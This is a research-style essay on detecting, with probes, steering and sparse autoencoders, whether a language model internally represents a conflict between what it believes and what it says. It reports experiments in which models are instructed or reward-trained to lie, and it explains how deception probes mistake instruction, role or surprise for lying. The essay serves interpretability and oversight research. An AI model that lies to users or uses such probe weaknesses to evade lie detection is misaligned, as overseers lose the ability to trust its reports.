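# Causal tests for a belief–output mismatch feature in neural networks

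## What a mismatch feature is and what can be mistaken for one

Language models sometimes produce statements that conflict with what they otherwise treat as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for lying, and one of its sample propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. This is true, since the rate was 11.4%. Suppose that a model affirms the proposition whenever someone asks plainly, but puts the rate below 5% when a user has it write a campaign leaflet. A researcher with access to the network's internals might find one state that goes with taking the proposition as true and another that goes with denying it, compare the two, and conclude that they disagree. The network itself may or may not contain a further state that represents this disagreement. Such a state would be a belief–output mismatch feature. If one exists, a monitor could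 read it directly, without first working out what the model believes about poverty rates or anything else.

"Belief" here means the truth value that the model's internal state represents for a proposition, regardless of what the model outputs about it. The term doesn't imply consciousness or conviction. A belief feature is an internal state that varies with that truth value. The planned output is what the model is set to output before it generates the words, and the emitted output is the words in the transcript. An output feature varies with either. A mismatch feature varies with whether belief and output disagree, regardless of the value of each. It must therefore have the same value when a model represents the poverty claim as true but outputs a denial as when a model represents the claim as false but outputs an affirmation. Logicians call this relation exclusive or (XOR).

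### Belief against assertion, plan against emission

"Mismatch" can mean a conflict between what a model believes and what it asserts, or between what it planned to write and what the transcript contains. A model that plans a lie and then tells it has only the first conflict. A model has only the second when an experimenter writes the opening of its reply (a prefill) and includes a true sentence that the model had not planned to produce.

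This affects the choice of report, meaning the later behaviour that should depend on the mismatch. The question "Did you mean to say that?" suits a mismatch between plan and emission. A deliberate liar who answered it candidly would say yes, so a question such as "Is that true, as far as you know?" comes closer to testing for a mismatch between belief and assertion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that uses the first kind of question and does not depend on whether anything is true. The model receives a prefilled word and is then asked whether it intended that word or produced it by accident. When the experimenter adds the word's concept to the model's activations at an earlier point in the text, the model claims that it intended the word.

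A speaker can also say a sentence without asserting it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, study this through Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, while someone who reads the line off a worksheet does not. Zheng and colleagues asked models whether such sentences made sense coming from a speaker named Robin. Having Robin read the first half aloud raised the share of yes answers by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the same change added 6 and 15 points respectively. So an experimenter who has a model recite a false line makes its words differ from its beliefs, but arguably creates no mismatch between belief and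 assertion. The result is also limited evidence about the models' own assertions, because their reasoning traces suggest that they recalled a rule about the paradox and applied it to Robin, which they could do without tracking any conflict in their own output.

### The instruments

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the standard design, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back to it, so later layers can read what earlier layers added.

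Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in this space. If *h* is the residual stream at some token and *v* is a unit vector in the feature's direction, the feature's value is the dot product *v·h*. A direction normally combines many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not correspond to single neurons, but they found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as compactly as the learned features researchers had turned to instead.

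Researchers commonly find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations *h* as input. The typical probe is a logistic regression, which computes the probability σ(*w·h* + *b*) that, for example, the statement the model just read is true. In steering, the experimenter uses a direction *v* to change behaviour by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* during a run, where α sets the strength of the change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the share of honest answers on MASK from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model by Meta, from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. This result does not show what the vectors acted on. They could have changed the output, a general disposition to be candid, or some representation of conflict between belief and output.

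An activation swap is more specific than steering. The experimenter copies activations from one run, the source, over the corresponding activations in another run, the base. The base run then continues with values that the network computes for some input, which steering does not guarantee.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When the answer opened with a prefilled "Haggis is", the model reported a prefill. The researchers then took the stored keys and values (the records of earlier tokens that the model uses to process later ones) for the user's part of the conversation and swapped in those from a run in which the user had asked for a description of haggis. After the swap, the model no longer reported a prefill. Across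 five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. A swap could also make the model report a prefill when it had chosen the opening itself.

### Three hypotheses

In the leaflet example, the user might next ask whether the poverty figure is correct as far as the model knows. At least three mechanisms inside the network could produce the answer.

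The least interesting hypothesis is separate readouts, in which the network has a belief feature and an output feature but no later computation takes both as inputs. The report then depends on the belief alone, on the output alone, or on a habit such as apologising when challenged. This can be true even of a model whose lies look systematic from outside. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a chess program that searches through moves may play discovered attacks so regularly that opponents plan for them, yet contain nothing that represents a discovered attack. If an experimenter reverses the belief without changing the leaflet's words, the separate-readouts hypothesis predicts that any shift in the report will be in the same direction whether the leaflet denied or affirmed the claim. Under either of the other hypotheses,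 the direction depends on what the leaflet said.

The next possibility is a bundle, a set of directions that stores both belief and output but not the relation between them. Later layers read both and work out whether they agree when needed. An experimenter should be able to swap only the belief part of a bundle and see the report reflect the new pairing of belief and output. Separate readouts would not respond to the pairing, and a mismatch variable has no belief part to swap.

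On the last hypothesis, the network computes the mismatch as a separate variable that later layers use. A state that tracked disagreement but had no effect on later layers would not qualify. If the hypothesis is right, the mismatch variable can be changed without changing the belief or the output. Copying it from a run with a mismatch into a run without one should make the model report that its statement conflicts with what it takes to be true, even though its belief about the poverty rate and the words in the transcript are unchanged. This could not happen with a bundle or separate readouts, because in both the mismatch can change only if the belief or the output changes.

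Different hypotheses can hold at different points in one computation. In the haggis experiment, the swap still worked when G. and Lindsey applied it after the answer was complete, just as the model began to assess it. Apparently the network kept the plan and the text separate and compared them only when asked. That looks closer to a bundle than to a mismatch variable that the model computes as it writes. But the experiment concerns a plan and the emitted text, and the relation between belief and assertion could work differently.

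### How experimenters fix the belief

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows what the model believes, which is usually inferred from its behaviour. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the consistent answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie. They ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, they record "no belief" and do not count any later statement as a lie. Separately, they put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, and they count its statement there as a lie if it differs from the belief.

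Such answers do seem to measure something. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of several models sixteen different questions and decisions about every case in a large set. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case, they fitted a single number as the model's degree of belief. In the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the remaining ones correctly about 80 to 95% of the time.

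Smith and colleagues dispute the step from the neutral context to the one with pressure, because a prompt meant to induce a lie may do something else. They argue that this happens in different ways in their two main cases. In a MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The model's belief may be intact here, but it isn't asserting anything. In the other case, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing nearly always ended the MASK personas. They conclude that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

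After GPT-4o had replied, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, using a follow-up designed to remove the pressure. Its reports agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the belief usually persists through the scenario, but it does not settle whether the original reply was an assertion or a performance.

Internal measurements have not settled the argument either. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model by Google, and followed it through role-play conversations. Their training examples included some in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, so that the direction would not merely track which answer the model was supposed to give. In a conversation about the model's consciousness,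 answers to questions on that topic still switched from factual to non-factual along this direction, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. When two copies of a model argued opposite positions, the readings alternated with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. If they are right, a direction that looks like a belief feature in short prompts partly follows the role in long ones, and a real mismatch could go undetected.

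*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less movement. It had models speak as historical figures and probed claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's luminiferous aether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the probe scores of these claims by only 0.05, and the model stood by them 14.2% of the time when challenged. The probes did register a larger change after training that induces emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful data make a model misbehave broadly. Scores for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims in 56% of trials.

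It is unclear why the two groups disagree. They used different models and induced the role in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings at the model's own yes-or-no answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs at the end of a statement in the user's turn. But when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their data with the statement in the model's turn, they got much the same result.

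Plain facts are also a safer subject for a mismatch experiment than moral questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate, but the debates were about moral dilemmas and about which requests are safe to answer. It also seems wise to measure the belief in the same run as the output. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about one case several times and found that roughly half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to take. However, Smith and colleagues note that a model's answers cannot be trusted while it is sustaining a lie, so the experimenter has to rely on its answers in other contexts or on a probe.

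### When a probe and an output disagree

Researchers found disagreements between probes and outputs well before anyone could interpret them. Probes for truth were often somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that the models knew the right answers and lied. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements separately on three sets of true-or-false questions. It compared the probability that a model gave to an answer with the probability that a linear probe gave to the same answer. The models were GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models without chat training.

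They sorted the disagreements by confidence. In what they call confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output each do better on different questions. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. They add that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and choosing to say another.

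Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets. On BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of short factual claims, had a sizeable number of "deception" cases. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, against 71.0% for the probe, which also made many errors. Some of the gap may come from training, since the probe had been trained on many labelled examples and the model on none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on both SciQ and CREAK. Averaging probe and output improved on the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, which would be odd if the output were just a corrupted copy of what the probe reads. Liu and colleagues concluded that most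 disagreements came from different prediction pathways, with little sign of a latent intent to say something false.

These proportions can't be assumed to hold for current chat models under pressure to lie, which are a very different case, but the same problem with the inference applies. Even if every confident contradiction on CREAK had been genuine, the contradictions would not by themselves show that the model represents a disagreement. The researchers made the comparison, between the output of a classifier they had trained and the output of the model, and separate readouts would produce the same numbers.

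## Building data in which belief, output and mismatch vary separately

A probe picks up whatever separates its training examples, so a probe for mismatch needs examples in which nothing simpler separates the mismatched cases from the rest. The natural starting point is to include all four combinations of belief and output. Let *b* be +1 if the model represents the proposition as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let *o* be +1 if the model affirms the proposition and −1 if it denies it. The mismatch is then *m* = −*b·o*, which is +1 when belief and output differ and −1 when they agree. The poverty example can supply all four combinations if a rival party also orders a leaflet, in which the model tells readers that the rate was above 20%.

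| Situation | Belief *b* | Output *o* | Mismatch *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly, the model affirms "above 5%" | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| In the original leaflet, it denies "above 5%" | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| In the rival leaflet, it affirms "above 20%" | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Asked plainly, it denies "above 20%" | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If each cell holds the same number of examples, *b*, *o* and *m* all average zero. The covariance of *m* with *b* is then the average of *m·b*. Since *m·b* = −*b*²·*o* = −*o*, that average is also zero, and the same calculation works for *o*. Someone who sees only the belief, or only the output, therefore cannot guess the mismatch better than chance.

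A linear readout can't detect mismatch in all four cells, even when it sees both belief *b* and output *o*, each coded as ±1. It computes *w₁b* + *w₂o* + *c* and signals a mismatch when the result is positive. To get both mismatched cells right it needs *w₁* − *w₂* + *c* > 0 and −*w₁* + *w₂* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. The matched cells need *w₁* + *w₂* + *c* < 0 and −*w₁* − *w₂* + *c* < 0, which together give *c* < 0. No weights meet all four conditions, so the best linear readout gets three of the four cells right. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits this observation to Minsky and Papert. A linear probe on real activations therefore can't classify all four cells by adding a belief feature and an output feature. It needs something more, perhaps a direction for the product *bo*, although such XOR directions are apparently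 common in models, according to work by Marks cited in *Compressed Computation* (2025).

The four cells also give a simple way to look for that direction. The average activation in a cell can be written as *a* + *b***u** + *o***v** + *m***w**, where **u**, **v** and **w** are the contributions of belief, output and mismatch. Adding the averages of the two mismatched cells and subtracting those of the two matched cells leaves only 4**w**. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same contrast for a different pair of properties, truth and negation. It writes each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and subtracts the truth direction of the negated forms from that of the affirmative ones.

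### When a cell is missing

If a researcher had collected only false denials, the rival leaflet would be missing from the data. In the three remaining cells, *m* = *b* − *o* − 1 exactly, so a probe that subtracts output from belief scores perfectly even if the network does not represent the relation between them. The formula fails only in the missing cell, where it gives −3 and so classes the rival leaflet's lie as a match. Dropping any other cell leaves a similar formula.

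Using only propositions that the model takes to be true is worse, because *b* is then always +1 and *m* = −*o*, so the "mismatch probe" is an output probe with its sign reversed. This mistake is easy to make because a list of well-known facts is the obvious starting point.

Rewording a question from "above 5%" to "5% or below" reverses both *b* and *o* but leaves *m* unchanged, so the same lie is a false denial under one wording and a false affirmation under the other. Asking every question both ways therefore fills both mismatched cells from the same facts. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, balanced their questions in a similar way. They had three models play 15 personas who reject established facts, with about 100 questions each, and aimed for equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer. A Ptolemaic astronomer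 has to deny that the Earth travels around the Sun, while a conspiracy theorist has to affirm that the Moon landing was staged. They kept only questions that the same models answered correctly as ordinary assistants.

When the model answers in full sentences, even a balanced table cannot distinguish a mismatch feature from a feature for false sentences. The model represents its answer as false in exactly the two mismatched cells, so a feature for false sentences would pass every check so far, even if it responded in the same way to a false sentence in a textbook. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can put the same sentences in the user's turn or have the model quote them. A feature for false sentences should still respond there, but a mismatch feature should not, because the model has asserted nothing.

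### Allies, rivals and aliased labels

Two labels are aliased when they agree on every example, so the data cannot show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

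Each trial has four labels:

- *Truth* is the secret bit.
- *Action* is the answer that the rules prescribe, which is the true bit for an ally and its complement for a rival.
- *Token* records whether the letter for that answer comes first or second in the alphabet.
- *Emitted* is the answer that the model actually gives.

Because the letters change, *token* varies independently of *action*, and a probe can't appear to detect truth just by recognising a particular letter. But *truth* and *action* have the same 0/1 labels on ally trials, so fitting a truth probe on those trials alone produces the same probe as fitting an action probe on them.

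Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example labelled 1 gets a higher score than a random example labelled 0, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. On rival trials *action* is 1 − *truth*, so switching from one label to the other swaps the two groups and turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*. The ally-fitted probe's two AUROCs on rival trials summed to one, up to rounding error, in all 751 combinations of run and layer, but this only confirms that the code is right, since the result follows from the labels.

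The main test used Google's Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning had taught it the game. The model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-fitted truth probe scored 0.006 on these trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the low score does not show that training had taught the model to hide or discard the truth. By the identity, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.994 at detecting the prescribed answer.

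Four more reward-trained policies, built on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, lied to rivals almost every time and showed the same inversion, with the ally-fitted probe scoring at most 0.056. In the Gemma runs, though, the probe still ranked the truth correctly in the earlier layers and inverted only in later ones. In two policies that lied to rivals about half the time, it did not invert even at the final layer, where it scored 0.815 and 0.969.

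Jayabahu split the trials from those two policies by the secret bit and found that each policy always gave rivals the same answer. The Llama policy always told them 1, which is a lie only when the bit is 0. It never answered 0 when the bit was 1, so its trials fill only three of the four cells, and a linear combination of truth and answer is enough to predict mismatch. You can't see this from an overall lying rate near one half, or from a check that the model uses both letters equally. Jayabahu recommends reporting lying rates separately for each true value.

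In a variant of the game, the prompt gives a rule for the bit instead of stating it. It might state that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is then the XOR of two facts, which queue is longer and whether the rule is "greater than" or "fewer than". In Gemma-2-9B, probes recovered each fact perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but a probe for the bit stayed near chance there (0.442 and 0.530) and succeeded only deeper in the network. So the linear probe did not compute the XOR from the two facts itself. When Jayabahu kept only the "greater than" rule, the bit became the same thing as which queue was longer, and a probe reached 1.000 at layer 8. On trials with the rule reversed, that probe fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, because with half of the XOR table missing it had learned only which queue was longer.

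### Refitting, and what the game leaves open

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt to test whether the prompt changes what a model represents, but this can suggest a reversal in the representation that a fixed probe does not show. Jayabahu gave the same Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes fitted on ally trials separately for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, but both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation would not have revealed a problem with either.

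Frozen probes can also transfer poorly. Jayabahu fitted probe directions on prompts that stated the bit, and they scored as low as 0.282 on prompts where the model had to infer it. Probes refitted on the second kind of prompt reached 1.000. It seems best to report results for both frozen and refitted probes, as Jayabahu suggests.

Jayabahu acknowledges limits to the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, with no comparison at equal size, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the recovered direction may just reflect a retained copy of it. The inferred version provides evidence against simple copying, but there the instructed Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to train a reliable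 liar by reinforcement learning failed.

The result also concerns only decodability. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which an overseer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

### The instruction to lie

The game can also confound mismatch with role. Mixing allies and rivals separates truth from answer, but the rules require a match for every ally and a mismatch for every rival, so role is identical to prescribed mismatch. If the model always obeys, role is also identical to actual mismatch. A linear probe can then get every trial right by detecting the word "rival", even though all four cells are full and belief and output are balanced and uncorrelated with mismatch. The XOR argument doesn't rule this out because it assumed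 that the probe had only belief and output to work with.

The same thing happens in any dataset where lies appear only because someone asked for them. Adding a few examples that break the pattern may not be enough. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network that learns an XOR, coded just like *m* above, from data with one extra input that usually agrees with the answer. The network learns to use the extra input first. This result is not about probes, but a probe could pick up a shortcut in a similar way.

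*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes instruction pairs as the standard training data for deception probes. In each pair, the same statement follows an honest instruction in one version and a deceptive instruction in the other. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on these pairs detect the intent to lie more than the lie itself, and they often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

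Jayabahu calculated how often the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree. On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with equal numbers under each instruction, the agreement rate is ½[(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive], where *d* is the rate of lying under the given instruction. For a Gemma model that never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one, the agreement rate is 1, so no test on such data can tell the labels apart. For a less obedient Llama model, with lying rates of 11.8% and 68.8%, it is about 0.785. The labels differ only when the model disobeys, so obedient models produce few informative trials. Finding 25 trials on which a model was told to lie but didn't takes around 500 attempts if the model obeys 95% of the time, and 2,500 if it obeys 99% of the time.

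In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value, so nothing in the data was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new episodes and wordings. The reverse test used the model's own answers to check whether an instruction probe could identify the trials on which the model had really lied. Only two of the five held-out wordings had enough failed lies to check. Their AUROCs at the final layer were 0.607 and 0.080, one above chance and the other below.

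Von Klinski and colleagues found the same weakness in probes from earlier work. In their basic persona data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone predicts the label. When they put both kinds of answer under the persona prompt, one instruction-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning that it tended to rank truthful answers as more likely to be lies than false ones.

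### Lies that fail

When a model told to lie gives the true answer anyway, the instruction to lie is present without a mismatch between belief and output. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used such trials in *Representations in Motion* to work out what their directions were measuring. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false, using one prompt for honest answers and 156 for lies. This design crosses the statement's truth with the instruction, but it doesn't cross belief with output, because an obedient model's output follows from the statement's truth and the instruction.

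Yang and colleagues computed an honest–lie direction as the difference between the average activations of trials where the model followed an instruction to be honest and trials where it followed an instruction to lie. These groups differ in both instruction and outcome, so the direction could reflect either. The failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but told the truth, distinguish the two fairly well. Along this direction, their activations stayed close to those of the successful lies through the layers. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the deceptive context regardless of what the model ends up saying. Without the failed lies, a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a mismatch direction.

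Yang and colleagues also computed a direction between successful and failed lies, and along it the failed lies lined up with the honest trials. This direction is the better candidate for mismatch because both groups of lying trials include the instruction to lie. It might equally represent obedience. The honest trials count somewhat against that reading, because the model follows its instructions in them, yet they line up with the failed lies, where it doesn't. But the comparison rests on few failures. When they grouped the 156 lying prompts by outcome for another analysis, only 6 were failures.

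That other analysis compared the direction from false statements to true ones under honest and lying prompts. The two directions were much the same in early layers but nearly opposite by the late layers, which resembles what Jayabahu saw in the ally-fitted probes. One plausible explanation is that late layers are organized largely by the answer the model is about to give, which is the reverse of the truth when the model is told to lie.

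### Mismatches that no instruction announces

Failed lies provide only trials in which belief and output match despite an instruction to lie. They are scarce and not a random sample. In Jayabahu's data, the share of lies that failed ranged from none to 30.9% depending on the wording of the instruction, so the failures may partly reflect unclear instructions. Some may actually be successful lies. If the model wrongly believes that a statement is false and lies by affirming it, its answer is true, and labeling by the facts would wrongly count the trial as a match. The experimenter therefore has to label these trials by the model's measured belief.

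Prefilled answers are the most flexible source, since the experimenter can pair any answer with any instruction, but they confound mismatch with authorship and surprise. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' replies that argued against the models' stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9 to 35% of cases, and it never denied writing its own text. In many other cases it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as inserted. Differences in style mainly affected whether models flagged the insertion, while conflicts with their preferences mainly affected whether they reverted. The cells where belief and output match therefore need prefilled answers too, preferably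 in the model's own style.

Surprise is harder to balance. G. and Lindsey found that models represent how unlikely the latest token was under their earlier predictions, and that this representation affects how confidently they continue. Under an ordinary prompt, a false answer is nearly always the unlikely one, so a surprise feature would look like a mismatch feature. Under an instruction to lie, the true answer is the unlikely one. This suggests prefilling both answers under both instructions, which makes eight cells. If the instruction *c* is coded as +1 for lying and −1 for honesty, and the model expects to obey, then surprise is −*m·c*. With the same number of examples in each cell, mismatch is uncorrelated with both instruction and surprise, so by the argument at the start of this section, no linear combination of instruction and surprise can reproduce it.

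Von Klinski and colleagues built something close to this. They started with plain true and false statements and added questions under a system prompt that demanded the wrong answer, prefilling both the right answer and the wrong one. The model gave the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability it assigned to the pair. A linear probe trained on the mixture scored 0.980 on the persona data and 0.976 with both answers under the persona prompt. The probe may still be detecting false sentences in general, and other confounds probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for particular confounds almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 with both answers under the persona prompt.

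An incentive can produce a lie without any request for one, as with the leaflet in the poverty example. But the scenario itself may work as an instruction to role-play, which is the objection Smith and colleagues raised to MASK. These lies are also hard to compare cleanly with instructed ones. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the prompt for instructed lies adds a deceptive role and worked examples, so the two settings differ in more than the instruction.

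Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that their detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but performed at or near chance on uninstructed lies. We would expect this pattern from a detector of instructions. But some of the uninstructed "lies" are doubtful. In one example, the reply labelled deceptive is meant to conceal that explosives had passed through a logistics system's checks, but it discloses this, as the truthful reply does.

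Slips, where the model says something wrong without meaning to, involve neither instructions nor incentives, but uncertainty is an obvious confound. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examined trials in which a model gave a wrong answer and then endorsed it when asked to check. The model still changed its answer in 26.8% of these trials. Activations at a single token before the checking instruction predicted which answers it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.556 for a baseline that used only the model's behaviour. If the model was unsure throughout, it may have had no settled belief for its answer to contradict.

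Experimenters can also insert errors into a model's answers to questions it can answer easily. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) covertly replaces every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model is still writing. When "doormat" appeared in Qwen2.5-14B's sentence about the English alphabet, the model attributed it to a typo by the user. Qwen2.5-72B apologised when "rowboat" appeared after the number of days in a week, and explained what it had meant to say. These words are so out of place that a feature for nonsense would respond to them too, not just a mismatch feature. The apology also shows that a model may accept blame for an error it did not make.

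## Finding a candidate feature and why decoding it is not enough

Once the four cells are full and balanced, the easiest way to get a candidate feature is to train a linear probe to distinguish mismatched examples from matched ones and use its weight vector as the feature's direction. The probe may still learn something that only correlates with the label. For example, the probe for grammatical categories in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) may succeed mainly by detecting particular words.

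It matters that the probe is linear, because a quadratic probe can multiply a linear reading of the belief by one of the output, so it would succeed on a bundle as easily as on a mismatch variable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studies probes built from such products and reports that they beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points on a task about agreement between tokens. That could be an advantage for a monitor, which only has to be accurate, but quadratic probes are a poor way to find out what the network has computed, because the probe may have done the multiplication itself.

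### Difference of means

The experimenter can also get a direction without training anything. In the ordinary method, which *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes, the researcher records activations at the last token of the prompt under two conditions, averages each set and subtracts. For mismatch, the subtraction has to isolate an interaction, meaning an effect of the output that depends on the belief. Write **μ**₊₋ for the average activation in the cell where belief is +1 and output is −1, and likewise for the other three. The candidate is the earlier contrast between mismatched and matched cells, divided by four and rearranged:

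**w** = ¼[(**μ**₊₋ − **μ**₊₊) − (**μ**₋₋ − **μ**₋₊)].

Each bracket is the effect of switching from affirming a proposition to denying it, the first when the model represents the proposition as true and the second when the model represents it as false. Any effect of denial that is the same in both cases cancels out.

An experimenter has to average each cell separately. Suppose they instead pool 900 false denials with 100 false affirmations and subtract the average of a balanced set of matched examples. In the four-cell notation, the result is 2**w** + 0.8**u** − 0.8**v**, which includes substantial belief (**u**) and output (**v**) components.

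*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) used a similar double subtraction to study what safety training changes. In three models, the main direction of the plain difference between activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with a known direction for refusing harmful requests (identical directions have a similarity of 1). The similarity was low because a shift common to harmful and harmless requests dominated the difference. Subtracting the average shift on harmless requests raised it to between 0.50 and 0.86.

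The formula returns a vector even when there is no interaction. With *n* independent examples per cell and the same covariance Σ within each cell, noise alone gives **w** an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/(4*n*), which can be large because the trace sums variances over thousands of coordinates. The candidate therefore needs testing on examples not used in the averages. Real interactions may also be uncommon. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same kind of contrast to models' behaviour rather than their activations, and only 12 of 405 contrasts survived correction for multiple testing.

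### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This is written *h* ≈ Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. The experimenter can search the dictionary for a feature that is active in both mismatched cells and inactive in both matched ones.

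The candidate should be a single feature. In the standard autoencoder design, each *fᵢ* is a weighted sum of the activations with negative values set to zero. From a bundle, one such feature could compute max(0, *b* − *o* − 1), which is 1 for false denials and 0 in the other three cells, and a second could compute max(0, *o* − *b* − 1), which responds only to false affirmations. Their sum would identify mismatches perfectly, even though the autoencoder computed it rather than the model. A single such feature cannot pick out both mismatched cells from a bundle, for the same reason that a linear readout can't.

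The SAE's dictionary may also leave out the signal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published probe for code that cheats its tests to an SAE's reconstruction of the activations in Qwen3-8B. Only 26% of the probe's margin between honest and cheating code remained. Removing the SAE features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. They also cite Ma and colleagues, who found that features selected by contrasting reasoning with other text often respond to particular words.

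A dictionary can also show how arbitrary a probe's weights are. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000, but as the penalty increased, the 30 dictionary features with the largest weights overlapped less with those of the unpenalised probe. The Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features in either list) fell from 0.62 under the weakest penalty to 0.07 under the strongest. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore yield quite different candidate features.

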